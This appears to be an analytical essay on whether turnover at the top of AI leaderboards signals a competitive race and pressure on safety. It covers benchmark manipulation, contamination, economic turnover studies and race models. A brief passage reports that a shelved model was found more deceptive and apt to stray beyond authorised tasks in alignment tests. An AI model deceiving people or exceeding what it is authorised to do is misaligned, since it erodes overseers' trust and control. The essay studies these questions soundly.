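Studies including *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) have found that vote-based rankings are vulnerable to manipulation. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how quickly people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It began adding reCAPTCHA checks and logins while working with the 2025 study's researchers, some of whom helped to run Arena. The researchers concluded that these defences made manipulation substantially more expensive.

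Arena has filters for unusual voting patterns and for attempts to identify a model, but it isn't known how many false votes get through. Manipulation could keep a leader in first place or displace it.

### Training for public tests

LMArena's objection to the ArenaHard experiment makes the experiment more relevant to composite indexes, which rely on fixed tests, some with AI judges. A small amount of well-chosen training data can raise a test score a lot without improving results elsewhere. Combining many tests in an index dilutes such a gain, but what remains can still be enough for first place. On the Artificial Analysis index, 10 extra percentage points on a test with a 15% weight add 1.5 points to the total, which is more than Claude Fable 5's one-point lead there in July 2026.

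Training for one test can raise a model's ECI by an amount that depends on the test's slope and on how many other scores the model has. Suppose a model should score 50% on WeirdML but scores 60% after training for it. That score alone would suggest a capability 5 points too high. If the model has ten equally informative scores, its ECI rises by about half a point. If it has only four, the minimum for inclusion, its ECI rises by more than a point, which is about half the typical step between leaders. New models often have the fewest scores, so training for a test can raise their ECI the most.

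Models can also learn a test's answers by accident, because questions and solutions spread across the web and end up in training data. This is called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warned in February that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing software problems, was increasingly contaminated, and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro.

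The Chinese version of OpenAI's announcement, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), reports a review of the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of the reviewed tasks rejected correct solutions, so at least 16% of the whole test was faulty. A model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would therefore score at most 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With scores this close to the limit, a few remembered solutions could decide which model came first.

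Contamination tends to favor newer models, because their training data may include solutions published after older models were finished. A newer model can therefore take first place without being more capable. Artificial Analysis has reduced this risk by giving more weight to tests with private questions or answers, and its current index of nine tests doesn't include SWE-bench Verified.

### High-effort settings

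A model can also rank higher because its provider or the leaderboard runs it at a more expensive setting. Arena added Claude Sonnet 5.5 to its web development table at "high" effort on 29 September 2026 and at "xhigh" on 1 October, then to its agent table at "max" on 2 October. Figures on how many customers use the highest settings don't seem to be public, but most people are unlikely to choose slower, more expensive answers for everyday questions.

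Models have the ability they show at these settings, whereas contamination inflates scores beyond a model's ability. But where a leaderboard lists settings in separate rows, a move in first place from "high" to "max" could count as a lead change, though never as a provider change.

### Effects on turnover

Access to Arena's data has not been enough to keep a company near the top. OpenAI had the largest estimated share in early 2025, yet its best model was 23rd on the text table in November 2026. Google, which had the second-largest share, held the top two places that month, and the data may have helped it.

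Noise makes long leads less likely, whoever holds them. Huang, Shen and colleagues could change the leader by deleting two votes, so a small random shift in scores can end a close lead. The directions in the table follow from how each bias works, but nobody has yet measured how many lead changes each one adds or prevents.

| Source of bias | Where it applies | Possible size | Likely effect on turnover |
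|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in votes | Arena | Two of 57,477 votes decided first place in one dataset | Raises it |
| Best-of-N selection | Arena | About 10 points of luck from 27 equal variants | Raises it through brief false leads |
| One-off tuning to voters' tastes | Arena | Up to about 43 points for length and 16 for agreement | Raises it until rivals catch up or Arena adjusts |
| Training on Arena's questions | Arena | About 200 points on ArenaHard, unknown on Arena | Lowers provider changes if established companies have more data |
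| Showing leading models more often | Arena | Tenfold differences in peak exposure | Lowers provider changes |
| Retiring old models | Arena | Wrong orders in small simulations | Probably little effect on first place |
| Vote manipulation | Arena | Unknown | Could raise or lower it |
| Training for public tests, or contamination | Composite indexes | 1.5 index points for 10 points on a heavily weighted test | Raises it by favoring new models |
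| Listing effort settings separately | Arena and Artificial Analysis | Unknown | Raises lead changes but not provider changes |

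## Whether turnover tracks competition and pressure on safety

Even a perfect record of lead changes would be evidence of a race only if first place changes more often when companies compete harder. Economists have studied a similar question in ordinary markets since at least the 1960s, using sales or assets instead of test scores. They have found some support for the link, but also industries where it doesn't hold and theoretical models in which it is reversed.

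### Turnover in ordinary markets

Economists usually track market shares as well as which firm leads. An early example is the index in Hymer and Pashigian's *Turnover of firms as a measure of market behavior* (1962). As Lima and Resende (2020) explain in *Market Share and Leadership Instability in Antitrust Analysis*, it adds up the size of the change in each firm's share of the industry's assets, whether the share rose or fell. A high total suggests that firms are taking business from each other.

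This index can differ sharply from a count of lead changes. Suppose three firms with 40%, 35% and 25% of an industry move to 36%, 39% and 25%. The lead changes, but the index is only 8 points. In another industry, the shares go from 60%, 25% and 15% to 45%, 25% and 30%. The index is 30 points, although the same firm leads throughout.

Some evidence supports using turnover as a sign of competition. In a study of Japanese manufacturing described by Lima and Resende, Kato and Honjo (2006) found that leaders kept their positions longer in concentrated industries and in those where the law had allowed cartels. Leaders changed more often in industries that were growing or spent heavily on research. The AI industry is growing and spends heavily on research, so it would probably have high turnover even if its companies competed no harder than those in other industries.

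*Competition and Market Share Variation* (Ogur, 1978), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, compares three explanations for unstable market shares: price competition, frequent new models, and customers switching suppliers at random. If price competition were the cause, shares should be steadier in concentrated industries, where firms can collude more easily. Ogur looked at the four leading firms in each of nine industries and found that shares were less steady in more concentrated industries, which fits random switching better. The evidence is weak because it covers only 36 firms, and the result was no longer statistically significant in a logarithmic version of the analysis.

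Competition authorities use turnover alongside other evidence. Brazil's merger guidelines recommend testing whether market shares are unstable. In *The State of UK Competition Report 2024*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reports "rank persistence", the share of an industry's ten largest firms that were also in the top ten in each of the previous three years. Average rank persistence has risen over the past 25 years, which the CMA interprets as a loss of dynamism.

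The CMA's preferred measure of market power is the markup, the difference between a firm's price and the cost of making one more unit. Average markups have risen by about 10% since 1997, so markups and dynamism both point to weaker competition across the economy. But when the CMA compared individual industries, it found no relationship between the two, which makes it harder to judge competition in a single industry, such as AI, from turnover.

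AI leaderboards also lack data on market share, which these measures mainly rely on. A rise in market share means that customers have moved, but a model can gain 10 points on Arena without anyone changing supplier. Leaderboards mix customers who may belong to different markets, such as programmers paying for an agent and students using a free chatbot. The record is also too short for the usual statistical tests for a single firm, which Lima and Resende say need at least 60 monthly observations. Arena's first table is only 43 months old.

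Whether we track models or providers matters even more here than when counting lead changes. By the CMA's measure, models would have almost no rank persistence on Arena, because most leaders leave the top ten within about seven months. Providers look much more settled, as only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the ECI since GPT-4 came out. The same record could therefore suggest either constant upheaval or three entrenched companies.

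### How long a lead should last

The Decoder read the seven-week median lead on the ECI as a sign of fiercer competition, but acknowledged that GPT-4 was an outlier when it came out. Economists have had the same trouble deciding what counts as a short lead. Sutton (2004) points out in *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate* that one economist can call a 20-year lead long and another short, because neither has a benchmark.

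Sutton's benchmark is a random walk, in which the gap between the top two firms is as likely to grow as to shrink. Leads in a random walk last longer than most people expect, so a firm can stay ahead for a long time without being more capable than its rival.

He tested the benchmark on 45 Japanese industries over about 23 years. He used the square roots of market shares because they fluctuate by similar amounts for large and small firms, whereas large firms' shares themselves fluctuate by more percentage points. For one test, he split the years after the two leading firms swapped places into two halves. In a random walk, the chance of another swap in the second half is exactly 50%, however volatile the industry. Of the 18 industries with enough data, 9 would be expected to have one, but only 5 did. A second test, of all 45 industries, found 11 first overtakings in 15 years against an expected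 14.7. Leaders lasted somewhat longer than chance would predict, though the second result was within the margin of error.

The benchmark doesn't apply directly to AI. A company's market share can rise or fall while it sells the same product, but a model's ability stays about the same after release while newer models get better. A leader that releases nothing new will almost certainly lose first place, so the no-reaction baseline used earlier assumes steady progress instead of a random walk.

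Sutton's case studies are more helpful because they show how rivals' reactions can keep the order unchanged. Japanese margarine makers constantly launched new varieties, but market shares barely moved because competitors quickly copied every success. Beer companies fought a "packaging war" in the late 1970s with similar results. But when Asahi, the fourth-largest brewer, introduced a dry beer in the 1980s, its rivals responded slowly and Asahi rose to second place.

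In those cases, market shares changed most when rivals failed to react. If AI companies matched each other's improvements equally quickly, they could spend years under intense pressure without changing places. But quick copying can also bring models so close together on a leaderboard that noise repeatedly changes their order. Copying could therefore produce very low or very high turnover, depending on how evenly the companies match each other.

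### What race models predict

Economists also model races directly, often as two firms competing for a patent. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, include both luck in research and each firm's reactions to the other. In their main model, the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and effort increases as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found a similar pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms work harder once the follower catches up.

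People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) randomly paired volunteers for a simulated patent race and found that average effort was highest when the two players were tied.

These results imply only a loose link between racing and lead changes. Firms race hardest when they are nearly level, which is also when a lucky discovery is most likely to change the leader. But the leader tries harder than the follower, so it tends to pull away again. Two companies working as hard as they can could also stay a point apart for a year without changing places.

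The possibility of being overtaken can matter more than how often it happens. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower keeps competing only if it has some chance of jumping ahead. Otherwise it should give up, even if it is only slightly behind. A leader might therefore work hard for years to avoid being overtaken, without first place ever changing.

Fierce competition can produce fewer lead changes, according to *The evolution of market structure when there is a sequence of innovations* (Vickers, 1986). Whether one firm becomes increasingly dominant or the lead keeps changing hands through "action-reaction" depends on how the firms compete for customers.

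Suppose the leader makes a product for $8 and the follower makes it for $10, and both bid for an invention that would cut the cost to $7. If customers always buy from the cheaper firm, the winner can charge just under its rival's cost. The invention would earn the leader up to $3 a unit, because the follower's cost is $10, but it would earn the follower only up to $1, because the leader's cost is $8. The leader can therefore outbid the follower and stay ahead.

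When price competition is weaker, both firms can make a profit, and the follower may have more to gain from the invention than the leader, so first place may alternate. In this kind of market, frequent lead changes would suggest that the firms were competing less fiercely on price.

### When safety depends on the gap

The patent models cover effort but not danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

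Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

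When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its gap to the second team, Δ:

1. To win, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ.
2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
3. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer than this, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

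The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1 and a gap Δ of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, its safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

The number of teams and what they know also affect the risk. These results use the paper's formulas for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, with e at 1:

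| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A public leaderboard gives companies information about their rivals. In the example above, that information raises the risk of disaster from 33% to 42% with two teams but makes almost no difference with five. Adding teams is much more harmful in that example than publishing scores. For some other values, sharing the information makes the race safer. With two teams, e at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk falls from 78% to 67% when teams learn each other's capabilities.

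The race in this model happens only once, so the leader never changes. But if companies followed the same rule every month, the danger would depend on the gap between them, not on how often they swapped places. With e at 1, two companies that stayed 0.1 apart for three years would take very few precautions even if the lead never changed, while two that kept overtaking each other by 0.8 would be much safer most of the time.

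The model leaves out a lot, including regulation, lawsuits and the chance to learn from smaller accidents. In the model, the leader is under pressure to cut safety because rivals might overtake it. But in the experiment with volunteers described earlier, falling behind made people more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave more like the volunteers, the greatest danger may come from a company that never reaches first place and so never appears in a record of leaders.

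### Do companies act on their rank?

A leaderboard can add to a race only if companies care about their place on it. Some clearly do. Meta used an Arena score to promote Llama 4, and in July 2025 Business Insider reported that contractors training xAI's Grok had been told to raise its rank on WebDev Arena, Arena's ranking for web development. The report is unusually direct evidence because it concerns instructions for training a model, not just advertising.

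In 2025, people outside the companies also bet on which one would have the best AI model at the end of a month. The prediction market Polymarket took these bets and settled them using Arena scores, which gave some people a financial reason to manipulate votes. The bets show that Arena is a convenient public way to answer the question, but not that AI companies change their plans because of it.

A lab may care about some rankings more than others. In November 2026, OpenAI did far worse on Arena's text leaderboard than on the ECI. It may have tried and failed to please Arena's voters, or it may have decided that other work mattered more, as Meta did after the Llama 4 dispute.

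OpenAI's "code red" in late 2025 is better evidence that companies react to each other, but it's hard to separate the effect of leaderboard rank from everything else that worried the company. Gemini 3 was a strong product, Google had an enormous number of users, and OpenAI would have had reason to respond even without leaderboards. Altman moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT, which suggests that he was worried about losing users as well as about test results.

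It's also unclear whether OpenAI's response changed the leader on the ECI at the time. In an Epoch AI table whose newest models date from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro has 154.0 points and GPT-5.2, including its Pro version, has 152.0, so Google would still have been ahead after OpenAI's launch. The September 2026 data instead puts GPT-5.2 Pro two points ahead.

There seems to be no published study of how much usage or revenue a company gains from being first. Better models probably attract more customers whatever their rank, so comparing rank with sales would exaggerate the effect. When two models are only a few points apart on Arena, luck largely decides which is first, so researchers could compare usage of narrow winners and narrow runners-up. A consistent difference would suggest that customers respond to the rank itself. The researchers would need many close results and would have to allow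 for price cuts and advertising around each launch.

### The test of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, first place changed often while AI companies were showing some restraint. From the start of September to late November, the ECI, the Artificial Analysis index and Arena's text table together had about ten lead changes, about five of which were from one provider to another.

This burst is less remarkable than it sounds, because the same few models produced most of the changes on all three rankings. First place on the ECI changed three times between the start of September and 5 December. At its usual rate of about seven changes a year, we would expect about two in that period, and three or more about one time in four.

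During the same period, OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

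This decision would barely show in a count of lead changes. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and it had scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra, the ECI might have had one more lead change that autumn, but probably not another provider change, since an OpenAI model already held or shared first place. One lead change is well within normal year-to-year variation, so turnover would have looked much the same if OpenAI had ignored the tests.

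The case also doesn't fit a literal reading of Armstrong and colleagues' model. In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on the ECI at 169 points. With no gap, the model predicts that the leader will take no precautions, yet OpenAI had just shelved an AI system for safety reasons. The ECI may be a poor measure of the gap that matters, or the model may leave out reasons companies have to be careful, such as their reputation with customers.

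The decision also does not show that OpenAI was free of competitive pressure. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra only about seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. If it already expected to have a better model soon, it may have lost little by shelving GPT-6.1. Still, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws that would, among other things, make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is longer than the typical lead on the ECI, so a company that waited alone could easily fall behind.

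The wish for a law that binds everyone may therefore be a sign of a race, since a company that felt able to slow down by itself would have less need for such a law. But executives can also favor rules because the rules would hold back smaller competitors. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Turnover isn't evidence for one explanation over the other, because first place could have changed just as often under either.

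### What other indicators would add

The simplest improvement on counting all lead changes is to count only changes of provider, which would have roughly halved the total for autumn 2026. But this can miss close competition entirely. OpenAI held first place on the ECI from December 2025 to June 2026, so the count for that period would be zero.

The score gaps between providers' best models show how close the others were to the leader. These figures come from an Epoch AI table whose newest model is from May 2026, near the end of OpenAI's run. The last column converts points to months at the usual pace of 14 points a year.

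| Provider | Best model | ECI | Points behind OpenAI | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 6.6 |

Three rivals were within about four months of OpenAI, although none of them led. If companies work hardest when the gap is small, as in Harris and Vickers's model, these gaps are better evidence of how strongly companies were competing than the lack of change in which company held first place.

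The gap is also less sensitive to small revisions. In the May scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the ECI for two weeks from 19 February, 0.7 points ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex. The September data removes that lead, along with two changes in which provider was first, but the two companies were practically level in both versions. Larger revisions are still a problem, as with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and the gap should always be reported with a margin of error.

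Months behind the leader is a more intuitive measure than points, and it allows comparisons between rankings with different scales. One way to calculate it is to divide the gap in points by the pace of progress. At 14 points a year, Kimi K2.6 was 6.6 months behind. Another is to count the time since a model first scored at least as high, which gives five months because Gemini 3 Pro came out five months before Kimi K2.6. The second method doesn't require an assumption about the pace of progress, but it depends on when leading companies released their models.

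Epoch AI uses this kind of lag to track competitors who never reach first place. In 2026, the best open-weight models were on average about four months behind the best closed ones. According to Epoch AI's December 2025 data, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. All the leading models on the ECI in that period were American, so a count of lead changes between the two countries would be zero whether the Chinese companies were 4 months behind or 14.

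A short lag between the leader and a follower doesn't show that companies are hurrying. A follower can catch up because it copies published methods, because the leader has slowed down, or because both companies are getting better at the same tests. Market shares would help show whether customers were also switching.

None of these indicators measures the precautions that companies take, which determine the chance of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Tracking precautions would require records of when a company finished training each model, how long internal and outside testers had it, what problems they found, and whether the company delayed the launch to fix them.
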